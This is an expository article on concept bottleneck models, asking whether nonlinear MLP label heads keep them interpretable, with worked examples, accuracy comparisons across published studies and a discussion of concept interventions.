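# Do nonlinear label heads keep concept bottleneck models interpretable?

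## Concept bottleneck models and their label heads

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first scores an input on a list of concepts that people have named in advance, then computes its prediction from those scores alone. For example, a model for grading arthritis might score a knee x-ray for bone spurs and for narrowing of the space between the bones, then turn those scores into a grade. An ordinary neural network would compute the grade directly from the pixels, and there would be no reason to expect any single part of it to represent bone spurs.

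Researchers built systems of this kind for recognising faces and animals as early as 2009, but neural networks that learned the final label directly soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its name and its modern form. Its method, which applies to almost any neural network, resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the annotated value of its concept. People have to annotate the concepts only for the training data, since the trained model predicts them itself.

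In symbols, the model computes

ŷ = f(g(x)).

Here x is the input, such as the pixels of an x-ray. The concept encoder g maps x to a list of k concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and the label head f maps those scores to the predicted label ŷ. A hat marks a predicted value, so c and y are the true concepts and the true label. Papers also call f the label predictor or the task predictor. The encoder is normally a large neural network that nobody expects to read. Researchers disagree about whether f may be unreadable too.

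### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks, one of which is grading knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of patients who have knee osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, and each observation covers one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate the severity of the disease. The scale normally runs from 0 to 4, but Koh and colleagues merged grades 0 and 1, because most knees of grade 0 could not be told apart from those of grade 1 in the annotations, and used a scale from 0 to 3. Their ten concepts record bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space at particular places in the knee. Radiologists rely on these same features to assign the grade, so the concepts come close to defining the label.

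The bird task uses the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), now one of the field's standard benchmarks. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The crowdworkers who annotated the photographs disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. All birds of a species therefore have the same concept labels, even if the individual birds look different, whereas two knees with the same grade can have different labels.

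### Training, and what the head receives

There are three usual ways to train the two parts. Independent training fits the encoder to the annotated concepts and, separately, fits the head to predict the label from the true concepts; the two meet only when the model goes into use. Sequential training fits the encoder first, freezes it, and then fits the head on the concept scores that the encoder actually produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

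(label error) + λ × (concept error),

where the number λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ shrinks towards zero the concepts stop mattering and the result is an ordinary network with no bottleneck in any meaningful sense.

Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, point out that independent training keeps the head closest to what the concepts mean to people, but the head is then applied to noisy predicted scores that it was not trained on. Sequential training removes that mismatch. Joint training lets the label influence the concept scores, which allows concept leakage, where the scores carry information about the label beyond what the concepts mean.

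Whether the scores are hard or soft also matters. Suppose the encoder puts the probability of a bone spur at 0.55 for one knee and 0.98 for another. A model with hard scores rounds both to 1, so the head receives the same score for both knees. A model with soft scores passes on 0.55 and 0.98. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) makes this distinction and defines leakage as the information in the soft scores that helps predict the label and is missing from the hard scores.

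Not all of the 2020 models fit the division between hard and soft scores. The x-ray encoder predicts graded findings by regression, so its scores are real numbers rather than probabilities. In the sequential and joint bird models, the label head receives logits, the unbounded numbers that a network produces before converting them to probabilities. Both kinds of score are closer to soft scores than to hard ones.

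### Three kinds of label head

A linear head adds up the concept scores, each multiplied by a fixed weight:

ŷ = b + w₁ĉ₁ + w₂ĉ₂ + … + wₖĉₖ.

In a toy model that grades knees from two concepts scored between 0 and 1, the entire label head could be the formula grade = 1.2 × spur + 1.8 × narrowing. Changing the spur score from 1 to 0 lowers the grade by 1.2, however wide or narrow the joint is. When the label is a category, the head has one such formula per category and picks the category with the highest total.

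An MLP head (for multi-layer perceptron) is a small neural network over the same scores. With two hidden layers it computes

h₁ = φ(W₁ĉ + b₁), h₂ = φ(W₂h₁ + b₂), ŷ = w₃·h₂ + b₃,

where the W's are tables of learned weights and φ is a fixed nonlinear function, for example one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without φ the three steps would collapse into a single linear formula. With it, the effect of one concept can depend on the others: a spur might add a full grade when the joint space is narrow and nothing at all when it is wide. No single weight in the tables records that fact, and a reader would have to work it out from all of them together.

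*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced an embedding-based head, which takes a learned vector for each concept i instead of a single score. This vector is p̂ᵢĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ)ĉᵢ⁻, where p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, ĉᵢ⁺ is a "present" vector and ĉᵢ⁻ is an "absent" vector. The network computes both vectors from each input.

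Koh and colleagues, who named the concept bottleneck model, used a readable linear head for the birds and an unreadable three-layer MLP for the x-rays. They reused architectures that had already worked well on each task, and gave no argument about interpretability for the difference. They also tried a linear head on the x-rays, and were surprised that correcting the concepts helped it less than it helped the MLP.

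The linear bird head has more weights than the x-ray MLP. The MLP takes in 10 concepts and has hidden layers of 50 units, which makes about 3,050 weights. The bird head has 22,400, one for each pairing of 112 concepts with 200 species. It is still the readable one, because each weight has a meaning on its own ("a red wing counts this much towards cardinal"), although hardly anyone would read them all.

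Linear heads have been the most common choice since. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed the field in May 2026 and sorted its models by component. Of the 108 works in their table, 70 have a linear head, 16 have an MLP and one uses both. Another six use symbolic rules, three a graph neural network (a network that passes information along links between concepts), three a large language model and nine something else. The linear count is somewhat high because it includes Koh and colleagues, whose x-ray MLP the table leaves out, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, whose linear layer works on vectors rather than on scores that a person could look up. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, complain that researchers have put great effort into defining and learning concepts but little into designing the head,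 and that most models use one function for all inputs.

### Concept intervention

Because the label depends on the input only through the concept scores, a user can change a score and see the effect on the label. A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept value ĉⱼ with another, usually the true value cⱼ, and recomputes the label.

Suppose the toy model above scores a knee at 0.9 for spur and 0.5 for narrowing. The predicted grade is 1.2 × 0.9 + 1.8 × 0.5 = 1.98. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact and sets its score to 0. The encoder does not run again, so the narrowing score stays at 0.5, and the head recomputes the grade as 0.9. This corrects the prediction and also shows her that the model would have graded the disease about one step milder if it had not scored the knee as having a spur. An MLP head allows the same operation, and she can compare the old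 and new grades without knowing the head's weights.

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist by copying in the true concept values from the dataset. In the bird experiments, a single correction replaced all the wing-colour concepts together, because a birder who looks at a wing sees its colour at once. The sequential and joint heads in these experiments took logits as input, so there was no true value to copy in. Koh and colleagues instead used the 5th percentile of that concept's training logits for "absent" and the 95th for "present", a choice they called ad hoc.

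An intervention changes a concept score inside the model but does not change the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Entering the true value for swelling can improve the predicted grade, but reducing the patient's swelling would not change the arthritis. Interventions also assume that each score measures the concept it is named after. If the encoder predicts a concept badly, this may not hold, and there is little reason to expect the model to respond sensibly when someone overwrites the score.

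The label head must also have no source of information other than the named concepts. A sidechannel is any other path that carries information from the input to the head, such as a few extra unnamed units next to the concept scores. If the x-ray model had one, the radiologist could set the spur score to 0 while evidence of the spur still reached the head through the sidechannel. Koh and colleagues considered adding such a path for cases where the list of concepts is incomplete, but noted this drawback.

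### What "interpretable" can mean

People call these models interpretable in two separate senses, which Debot and Marra (2025) define in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. A prediction has representation interpretability if and only if the model derives it entirely from units of information that people can understand. A model has functional interpretability if and only if people can read the function from the head's inputs to the label. Debot and Marra grant that readability depends on the reader, and name linear layers, logic rules and small decision trees as the standard examples of readable functions.

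Their example shows that a model can have either property without the other. Take a model with a single sidechannel unit next to its concepts and a linear head over everything. Suppose the encoder has learned to write the label directly into the extra unit, and the head copies it out. The model has functional interpretability because anyone can read this head, but it has no representation interpretability because the prediction depends on a unit with no human meaning and ignores the concepts. Now suppose the extra unit holds a constant dummy value and a neural network replaces the linear head. The model has representation interpretability because the prediction depends only on named concepts, but nobody can read how the network combines them.

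By these definitions, a plain concept bottleneck model has representation interpretability whatever its head, as long as its scores are free of leakage, a condition Debot and Marra state in a footnote. The 2020 bird model then has both properties, and the x-ray model has only representation interpretability. The distinction builds on *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025), which calls the two properties semantic and functional transparency. Under the practical test it ties to both, a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and correctly predict its output.

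Someone may be able to forecast a model's output for one case but not for the rest. Local interpretability means understanding one prediction, while global interpretability means understanding what the model does on every possible input. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to the label head in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*. They count a model with a black-box head as locally interpretable, because interventions show how the concepts affect the prediction for a particular input. In their view it is not globally interpretable, which means nobody can inspect it before it is used and confirm that it follows a rule such as "never predict 'apple' when the concept 'blue' is active". For the knees, such a rule might be that a joint without spurs or narrowing never receives the top grade.

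One could try to get from local to global understanding by checking every case, but Barbiero and colleagues note that n yes-or-no variables have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten concepts, if they were all yes-or-no, would have 1,024 combinations, which a person could tabulate. The 112 bird concepts have about 5 × 10³³, which is far too many to check.

On one view, a model is interpretable enough with any kind of head, as long as it computes its label from named concepts and people can change those concepts and see how the label responds. On the opposing view, a model whose head nobody can read is still a black box, because people can't see how it gets from the named concepts to the label.

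## What a nonlinear head can compute and how much accuracy it recovers

The usual argument for an uninterpretable head is that it makes the model more accurate. A linear head gives each concept one fixed effect on the label, so it fails on some labels that depend on how concepts combine. The smallest example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two concepts is true.

### The exclusive-or case

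Suppose one concept, c₁, records whether a knee's joint space is narrow on the inner side, and another, c₂, whether it is narrow on the outer side. Each is 0 or 1. The label is "uneven wear", which is 1 when exactly one side is narrow. A linear head for a yes-or-no label predicts 1 when b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To label every knee correctly, its three numbers would have to satisfy four inequalities:

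| Narrow side | Label | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| inner only | 1 | b + w₁ > 0 |
| outer only | 1 | b + w₂ > 0 |
| both | 0 | b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0 |

The requirements for the two knees with label 1 add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0, and those for the two knees with label 0 add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. No values of b, w₁ and w₂ satisfy both, so every linear head misclassifies at least one of the four knees.

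A head with b = −0.5 and both weights at 1 gets three of the four cases right but misclassifies knees that are narrow on both sides. The result is worse if the head treats the label as a number and minimises squared error, as the 2020 x-ray model does with its grades. When the four cases are equally common, the best linear head then has both weights at zero and predicts 0.5 for every knee. Someone reading those weights would conclude that neither concept matters, although together they determine the label exactly.

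An MLP head with two hidden units solves the problem:

h₁ = max(0, c₁ + c₂), h₂ = max(0, c₁ + c₂ − 1), ŷ = h₁ − 2h₂.

The nonlinear function here, max(0, ·), is called ReLU (for rectified linear unit). The four cases come out as follows:

| c₁ | c₂ | h₁ | h₂ | ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit counts the narrow sides. The second is zero unless both sides are narrow, in which case its weight of −2 cancels the count. A person can check this head in a minute, but not one with a hundred units and a hundred concepts.

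A linear head could also compute the label if someone added a third concept, "both sides narrow", to the list. With c₃ = c₁c₂, the formula ŷ = c₁ + c₂ − 2c₃ is always correct. This works well when an expert knows which combination matters, but including every pair of the 112 bird concepts would add 6,216 concepts to the list.

With a suitable b, a linear head can represent many combinations of concepts, such as "both", "either" or "at least three of these five". It fails whenever a concept raises the label in some cases and lowers it in others, as in exclusive-or, but it can also fail when each concept always pushes the label in one direction. Suppose a knee counts as damaged if either side has both a spur and a narrow joint space. A knee with both findings on the inner side is damaged, and so is a knee with both on the outer side. A knee with an inner spur and outer narrowing is not, nor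 is one with an outer spur and inner narrowing. Each pair of knees contains all four findings once, so the head's totals for the two damaged knees have the same sum as its totals for the two undamaged knees. To classify all four correctly, that sum would have to be above zero for the damaged pair and at most zero for the undamaged pair, which is impossible. Two ReLU units, one for each side of the knee, would be enough to represent this rule.

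### Two sources of lost accuracy

A concept bottleneck model can be less accurate than a black box because its concept scores lack information that the label depends on, or because its head is too simple to combine the scores properly.

With hard concepts, the head receives nothing but a pattern of zeros and ones. The best possible head is then a lookup table that gives, for each pattern, the label that most often goes with it. The accuracy lost by a linear head splits into two parts:

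(black box − linear head) = (black box − best table) + (best table − linear head).

Some of the accuracy gap comes from information the concepts leave out, and some comes from the head being too simple. An MLP head can only reduce the second part, because it can at most match the best table from concepts to labels. De Santis and colleagues derive from a standard theorem about neural networks that a single head built from addition, multiplication and one function such as ReLU can approximate any continuous function of the concepts as closely as desired. This does not help when the label depends on something the concepts leave out.

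In one of their test tasks, for example, each image contains two handwritten digits with an arithmetic operator between them, and the label is the result of the calculation. The concepts record the two digits but not the operator. If the digits are 6 and 3, the answer could be 18, 2, 9 or 3, and a head that receives only the digits has to give the same answer in all four cases. The linear head is off by 8.54 on average, the MLP head by 8.65 and a black box by 2.12.

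Information can also be lost when the list of concepts is complete, because the encoder makes mistakes. In the bird example, each species has a single profile of concept labels. A linear head can score a species by counting how many of the bird's concepts match its profile, since this count is a sum with fixed weights. If the concepts are correct and no two species share a profile, the right species always scores highest, so a linear head would be as accurate as a nonlinear one.

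Nonlinear heads can recover most of the accuracy lost to a bottleneck, as their proponents commonly claim, only where the concept scores contain nearly everything needed to predict the label and the label depends on combinations of concepts that a linear head cannot represent. The accuracy gap between a linear head and a black box may come from information missing from the scores or from the limits of the linear head. Researchers can identify the source by changing only the head, but not from the size of the gap.

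Debot and Marra, who also use exclusive-or as an example, point out that a model with a linear head and a sidechannel will rely on the sidechannel even if the concepts are sufficient, because the sidechannel can supply combinations that the head cannot compute. In the knee example, one unnamed unit carrying the value of c₁c₂ would be enough. A model with a readable but simple head may therefore depend more on its sidechannel than an equally accurate model with an unreadable head.

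### Comparisons that change only the head

In the 2020 experiments on knee x-rays, a nonlinear head had no lost accuracy to recover. The sequential and joint models with an MLP head had a root mean square error of 0.418 on the 0-to-3 scale. An ordinary network with the same layers, trained without the concepts, had an error of 0.441, and one without the narrow layer had 0.443. When Koh and colleagues replaced the MLP with a linear layer, accuracy before any concepts were corrected was similar, though they give no figure. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network trained on all of it, so the concepts seem to have helped training.

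Accuracy did fall on the bird task. The ordinary network had a species error of 17.5%, compared with 19.9% for the jointly trained model and 24.3% for the sequential one. Both concept models used a linear head, so the difference between them came from the training and the concept scores it produced.

De Santis and colleagues ran a much cleaner comparison in 2026. They mainly propose a model that chooses among several heads, but they also tested a single linear head and a single MLP head. All the models, including the black box, which is a small network, start from the same precomputed image or text features. The heads learn from the true concepts, and yes-or-no concepts are given as 0 or 1, so the MLP cannot use concept probabilities. In the table below, the first five rows give accuracy and the last four give average error, where lower is better. The last column is calculated from their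 figures.

| Task | Linear head | MLP head | Black box | Share of the gap that the MLP closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 animals, 85 concepts | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.6% | no gap |
| 50 animals, 9 concepts | 74.2% | 74.5% | 97.6% | 1% |
| 200 birds, 112 concepts | 68.6% | 70.4% | 81.7% | 14% |
| 200 birds, 7 groups of concepts | 54.6% | 56.1% | 81.3% | 6% |
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 81.5% | 81.8% | 87.6% | 5% |
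| Position of a pendulum | 3.04 | 2.45 | 0.14 | 21% |
| Arithmetic with handwritten digits | 8.54 | 8.65 | 2.12 | none |
| Arithmetic problems in words | 5.43 | 4.97 | 0.79 | 10% |
| Formula on the position of a shape | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.93 | none |

In the two animal rows, the choice of head makes almost no difference. With all 85 concepts, the encoder gets 99.5% of them right, or less than one mistake per photograph on average, and the linear head does as well as the black box. With only nine concepts, among them "stripes", "flippers" and "solitary", accuracy falls by 23 points, and the MLP head recovers 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Nine yes-or-no concepts have 512 possible patterns, enough for each of the 50 animals to have its own, but many species share a pattern or differ from another species by only one concept.

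Of the five classification tasks, the MLP gains the most on the full bird task, 1.8 points out of a gap of 13.1. The encoder predicts 95.2% of the concepts correctly, so on average it gets about five of the 112 wrong for each bird. Most of the lost accuracy probably comes from these mistakes and from rounding every score to 0 or 1. The MLP's small advantage may mean only that wrong concepts affect it somewhat less.

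The pendulum is the one task here where a nonlinear head should help a lot. The concepts are the angles of the pendulum and of a light source, and the label is the pendulum's horizontal position, which equals 8 sin θ + 10 for a pendulum at angle θ. The angles run from −200° to 200°, and a straight line can't fit a sine over that range because the sine changes direction twice. The MLP head in the table also fit poorly, but it had only about three hidden units. In a separate experiment, an MLP head with 64 hidden units reduced the error to 0.46, which closes almost 90% of the gap. The true formula, applied to the predicted angles, has an error of 0.24. So a nonlinear head can recover most of the lost accuracy when the concepts are sufficient, the relationship is strongly curved, and the head is large enough.

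On the shape task, by contrast, even the true formula only lowers the error from 1.13 to 0.90, because the encoder's position estimates are imprecise. De Santis and colleagues conclude from all their tasks that an MLP is rarely the best choice of head, because readable alternatives often match it.

This comparison uses hard scores, which matters because a linear head may look better than it is when a linear encoder produces soft scores. If the encoder computes ĉ = Vx from image features x and the head computes ŷ = Wĉ, then ŷ = (WV)x, a single linear function of the features. The label then no longer depends on what the concepts mean, so high accuracy is not evidence that a linear head on those concepts is sufficient. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) identifies this problem in recent models that take their concept scores from vision-language models, which rate how well an image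 matches a phrase. It proposes a nonlinear encoder, a two-layer ReLU network, rather than a nonlinear head.

Better concepts are the obvious fix when information is missing. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that discovers concepts without human annotation and keeps only the ones that accuracy requires. It matched the accuracy of the black box it learned from on most of six image datasets, came within two points on two others, and beat it on one set of flower photographs. Concepts found this way may be harder for people to interpret than a radiologist's list, although AnyBottle's concepts scored at least as well as those of competing methods on a measure of consistency.

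### Variable stars

The comparison that most favours the claim that nonlinear heads recover lost accuracy comes from astronomy. *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (Yin, 2026) uses data from the European space telescope Gaia to sort stars whose brightness changes over time into six classes. The classes include two kinds of RR Lyrae star, classical Cepheids, and eclipsing binaries, which are pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. The dataset has 18,000 stars, 3,000 from each class. Yin used 15,300 of them for five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the stars is classified by a model trained on the other four fifths, and kept the remaining 2,700 as a final test set.

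The twelve concepts are physical quantities such as the star's colour, the length of its cycle, how much its brightness varies, and several numbers that describe the shape of its light curve. One, the fraction of the cycle that the star spends brightening, was not available in the Gaia catalogue, so that column is all zeros. The other eleven come straight from the catalogue or from simple calculations on it, so the models in the table below have no concept encoder and no concept prediction error.

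Despite the name, a "hard" model in the study passes on each concept as a single number that can take any value, not just 0 or 1. HardCBM has an MLP head with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and HardCBM-Lin has a linear head. SoftCBM represents each concept with four learned numbers instead of a probability, which makes it an embedding-based model.

| Model | What it does with the twelve numbers | Accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy on the test set | Interpretability, as rated by Yin |
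|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 300 decision trees, each correcting the ones before | 99.81 ± 0.11% | 99.89% | none |
| Random forest | 500 independent decision trees | 99.79 ± 0.09% | 99.85% | none |
| SoftCBM | four learned numbers per concept, computed from that concept alone | 99.12 ± 0.29% | 99.04% | partial |
| CEM | eight learned numbers per concept, computed from all twelve | 97.13 ± 0.36% | 96.70% | partial |
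| HardCBM-Cal | adjusts each concept using all twelve, then applies an MLP head | 96.97 ± 0.47% | 96.48% | partial |
| MLP | ordinary network with layers of 128 and 64 units | 95.84 ± 0.29% | 95.04% | none |
| HardCBM | MLP head | 94.41 ± 0.36% | 94.19% | full |
| HardCBM-Lin | linear head | 90.67 ± 0.85% | 88.85% | full |

The MLP head scores 3.7 points higher than the linear head in cross-validation. XGBoost scores 9.1 points higher than the linear head, so the MLP closes about 41% of that gap, or 48% on the test set. Yin also tried ordinary logistic regression, another linear method, which reached 91.7%. Measured from that baseline, the MLP closes only a third of the gap to XGBoost.

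Missing information can't explain the rest, because XGBoost classifies almost every star correctly from the same twelve numbers. An MLP could compute nearly the same function, but this one did not learn it. Yin used standard training settings without searching for better ones, so a larger or better-tuned MLP head might do much better. SoftCBM closes 92% of the gap. The four numbers it computes from one number hold no more information than that number does, so the improvement must come from a function that is easier to learn.

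XGBoost scores 5.4 points higher than HardCBM because it learned a better function of the same inputs. Yin attributes the gap to HardCBM's bottleneck, meaning a guarantee that the model depends only on named quantities, but the table does not support this. XGBoost takes in the same named quantities and nothing else, so by the definitions of Debot and Marra it has as much representation interpretability as HardCBM. The ordinary MLP, listed as having no bottleneck, is the same kind of network as HardCBM with wider layers, and it scores only 1.4 points higher.

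Some of the trees' lead may also come from how Yin filled in missing data. The catalogue lacks several values for three of the six classes, and Yin replaced them with constants. For example, every star in those three classes has a value of exactly 5.0 for how certain its period is. A decision tree can isolate that value with two cuts, but a linear head can't isolate it. When Yin replaced the constants in three other columns with random draws from real values, HardCBM lost 1.1 points. The trees may have gained more from the constants than HardCBM did, which would exaggerate their lead.

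The gap also depends on the proportion of stars in each class. In the full catalogue, eclipsing binaries and long-period variables make up more than 90% of the stars in these six classes, and HardCBM classifies both well. When the classes are weighted by their real proportions, its F1 score, which combines missed stars with false alarms, is 98.2%, compared with 99.8% for XGBoost.

Yin rates HardCBM as fully interpretable, the same rating as the version with the linear head, although nobody can read how its MLP combines the twelve numbers. Yin gives this rating because predictions pass through named quantities, and an astronomer can correct any of them and see the class change.

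## The case that concept interventions are enough

One way to defend an unreadable head is to argue that people don't need to read it, because they can learn what they need by changing concepts and watching the label. The argument has four steps:

1. The label head receives the named concept scores and nothing else.
2. A user can change one score, leave the others alone, and see the new label.
3. Each change tells the user whether the label depended on that concept in this case. If the original score was wrong, the change also corrects the model.
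4. A model that people can question and correct in this way, using concepts they understand, is interpretable. Nothing in the first three steps depends on how the head works, so this holds for an MLP head as much as for a linear one.

Koh and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2020, writing that interventions "make concept bottleneck models interpretable in terms of high-level concepts". Their example is the counterfactual explanation that if their x-ray model had not scored the joint space as too narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis. The model has an MLP head, so nobody would get this explanation by reading its weights.

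They contrasted this with two other ways of connecting a network to concepts. A network can predict the concepts alongside the label, but then changing a predicted concept doesn't affect the label. Researchers can also train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from a finished network's internal activations. In the 2020 experiments, the average concept error on the knees was 0.68 for probes and 0.53 for bottleneck models. On the birds, it was 9% for probes and 3% for bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe would not show how to alter the activations so that only one concept changes. A probe might show that a network represents a narrow joint space, but not whether the predicted grade depends on it.

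Debot and colleagues accept the argument for single predictions but reject step 4 as an account of the whole model, because a user learns only about the cases someone has tried.

### Correcting the knee and bird models

Koh and colleagues simulated the expert with an oracle that looked up the true concept values. It corrected the concepts in the same order for every knee x-ray. The researchers chose this order by correcting each concept on its own in a separate set of x-rays and ranking the concepts by how much this improved the grades. Correcting the top two reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on the 0-to-3 scale.

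The data preparation may exaggerate this gain. Radiologists recorded spurs and hardened bone only for patients who had reached grade 2 on the original scale in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues set these concepts to zero for everyone else. Some of the oracle's zeros therefore come from the patient's grades rather than a radiologist's assessment of these concepts, and they give the head information about the label that a radiologist might not be able to provide.

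The gain also depended on the training method. The independently trained model had slightly higher error than the others before any correction, but the lowest error after the oracle corrected all ten concepts. Its head had learned from true concept values, which are what the oracle supplies. A joint model trained with very little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01) got slightly worse when the oracle corrected it. Its bottleneck had named concepts, but its scores did not match them well enough for a true value to help.

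On the bird dataset, the oracle corrected groups of concepts in random order, and it took several groups to produce a large gain. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) needed 43 corrections to halve the error when they picked concepts at random, but only 12 when they started with the concepts whose predicted probabilities were closest to 0.5.

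Correcting every concept reduced the error on the bird dataset to zero. This is weak evidence that the head is good, because the full list of concept labels nearly determines the species. On a dataset of skin disease photographs, where the concepts don't determine the class this closely, the error was still about 29% after all 22 concepts were corrected.

Shin and colleagues also found cases where a false concept value improves the prediction. Most photographs of black terns show black underparts, but some show white ones, and the majority vote labels them all black. For a black tern with white underparts, changing the score to "black" can give the right species, while entering the true colour can give the wrong one. When they used each photograph's own labels instead of the majority vote, correcting randomly chosen concepts did not reduce the error at all, even though this model had a small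 MLP head.

In another test, they intervened only on birds for which the encoder had already predicted every concept correctly. The error still rose to more than seven times its original level, because they entered zero for any body part hidden in the photograph, so a hidden black wing counted as not black. This is a common practice, which Koh and colleagues also describe.

### Why the linear head responded less

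Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped the x-ray model less with a linear head than with an MLP, even though the two versions started out about equally accurate. They could not explain the difference and left the question to future work.

In their own results, the independent and sequential models have the same concept errors with either head, so the encoder can't be responsible for the gap. The gap also appeared with independent training, where both heads learn from true values, so the mismatch between predicted and true scores can't be the whole explanation. The difference must then lie in what the two heads compute. Shin and colleagues' experiments don't help explain it, since nearly all of their heads are linear.

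In their 2026 comparison of heads, De Santis and colleagues suggest a reason: a head probably responds better to corrections when its form is closer to the true relationship between the concepts and the label. They did not test x-rays, but a small example shows that this effect could produce the 2020 pattern.

Suppose a knee has grade 1 if it has a spur, a narrow joint space or both, and grade 0 otherwise, and that the four combinations are equally common. Both heads learn from the true concepts. A nonlinear head can compute this rule exactly. The linear head with the smallest squared error is

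grade = 0.25 + 0.5 × spur + 0.5 × narrowing,

which is off by 0.25 on every knee. Now suppose the encoder always gets the spur right but gets the narrowing wrong on one knee in four.

| Root mean square error | Nonlinear head | Linear head |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| After correcting the narrowing score | 0 | 0.25 |

Before correction, the nonlinear head is off by 1 on one knee in eight and exactly right on the rest. The linear head is off by 0.75 on the same knees and by 0.25 on the others, which gives the same total squared error. Correcting the narrowing score removes the encoder's mistakes, but the linear head still can't represent the rule.

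The real grade may behave like this, since radiologists match a knee to a description of each grade rather than adding up points. If so, the weaker response is evidence against the linear head as a model of arthritis, but it does not make the MLP easier to understand.

How well a model responds to interventions also depends on whether it was trained for them. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that interventions sometimes make predictions worse, and repeats an earlier explanation that ordinary training does not reward accurate predictions after a correction. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) simulates corrections during training and penalises a wrong label after them at least as heavily as one before them. The resulting models, which have embedding-based heads, improved significantly more with random corrections than the comparison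 models did.

### Corrections on data with a known rule

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a correction failed because of the model or the data. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Measuring What Matters* by generating pictures of fictional robots, which the model has to sort into two types, Glorps and Drents. The researchers set the rule that determines a robot's type from features such as the shape of its head and feet. An ordinary network trained on the pictures reached 88% accuracy.

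They trained a concept bottleneck model on the seven concepts the rule uses, then compared three sources of corrections: the true values, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on each concept, and a large language model that looks at the picture.

| Source of corrections | No corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
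| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

Correcting one concept to its true value is enough to make the model more accurate than the ordinary network. The expert helps most when correcting a single concept, probably because the expert is wrong a fifth of the time and so replaces some correct scores with wrong ones. The language model is about as accurate as the expert overall, but its corrections make the predictions slightly worse. Its mistakes are concentrated on whether the robot has knees, which is also the concept the encoder gets wrong most often.

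The knee concept also shows how a head can become less responsive to corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues required the head's weight for knees to be zero or more, as a user might do to encode a belief about the task. The true weight is negative, so training set it to zero. This made the model more accurate before any corrections, because the encoder's knee score was no better than chance. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points of accuracy, versus about 8 without the constraint. A head trained on an encoder's predicted scores may likewise put little weight on concepts the encoder predicts badly, which are the ones that most need correcting. This would fit the 2020 finding that independently trained heads gain the most from corrections.

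Corrections also can't supply a concept that is missing from the list. Another version of the model had separate concepts for the six kinds of foot in its training data, but the test robots had ten kinds. With every concept corrected, it was right on 77% of the robots with an unfamiliar foot and on 92% of the others. Its overall accuracy stayed about two percentage points below the ordinary network's.

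The worst results came when a vision-language model had labelled the concepts for training. Correcting concepts to their true values then reduced the bottleneck model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, the researchers rounded each of the bottleneck model's predicted concept scores to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, although none of the model's yes-or-no answers had changed. The head had been relying on leakage, so any intervention removed information that it needed.

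### Heads small enough to tabulate

Debot and colleagues object that interventions cover one input at a time. This objection is much weaker if the head has few possible inputs. Ten yes-or-no concepts with hard scores have 1,024 combinations, and a computer can quickly run the head on all of them and store the labels in a table. The table gives the same label as the head in every case, so it describes the head completely and could replace it.

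With the table, a user can check general rules without reading any weights. A radiologist could confirm that a knee without spurs or narrowing never receives the top grade by looking up the rows where those concepts are absent. To confirm that no finding ever lowers the grade, a computer would compare each pair of rows that differ in only one concept, which is 512 pairs per concept and 5,120 in all. Debot and colleagues say a black-box head does not allow this kind of check before the model is used.

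Computers can check tables that are much too long for anyone to read. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have about a billion combinations, which a small MLP can process in minutes. Such a check would have been useful for Skirzyński and colleagues' model, which classifies completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 are true, so exactly one of the 134 million combinations should give the label "valid".

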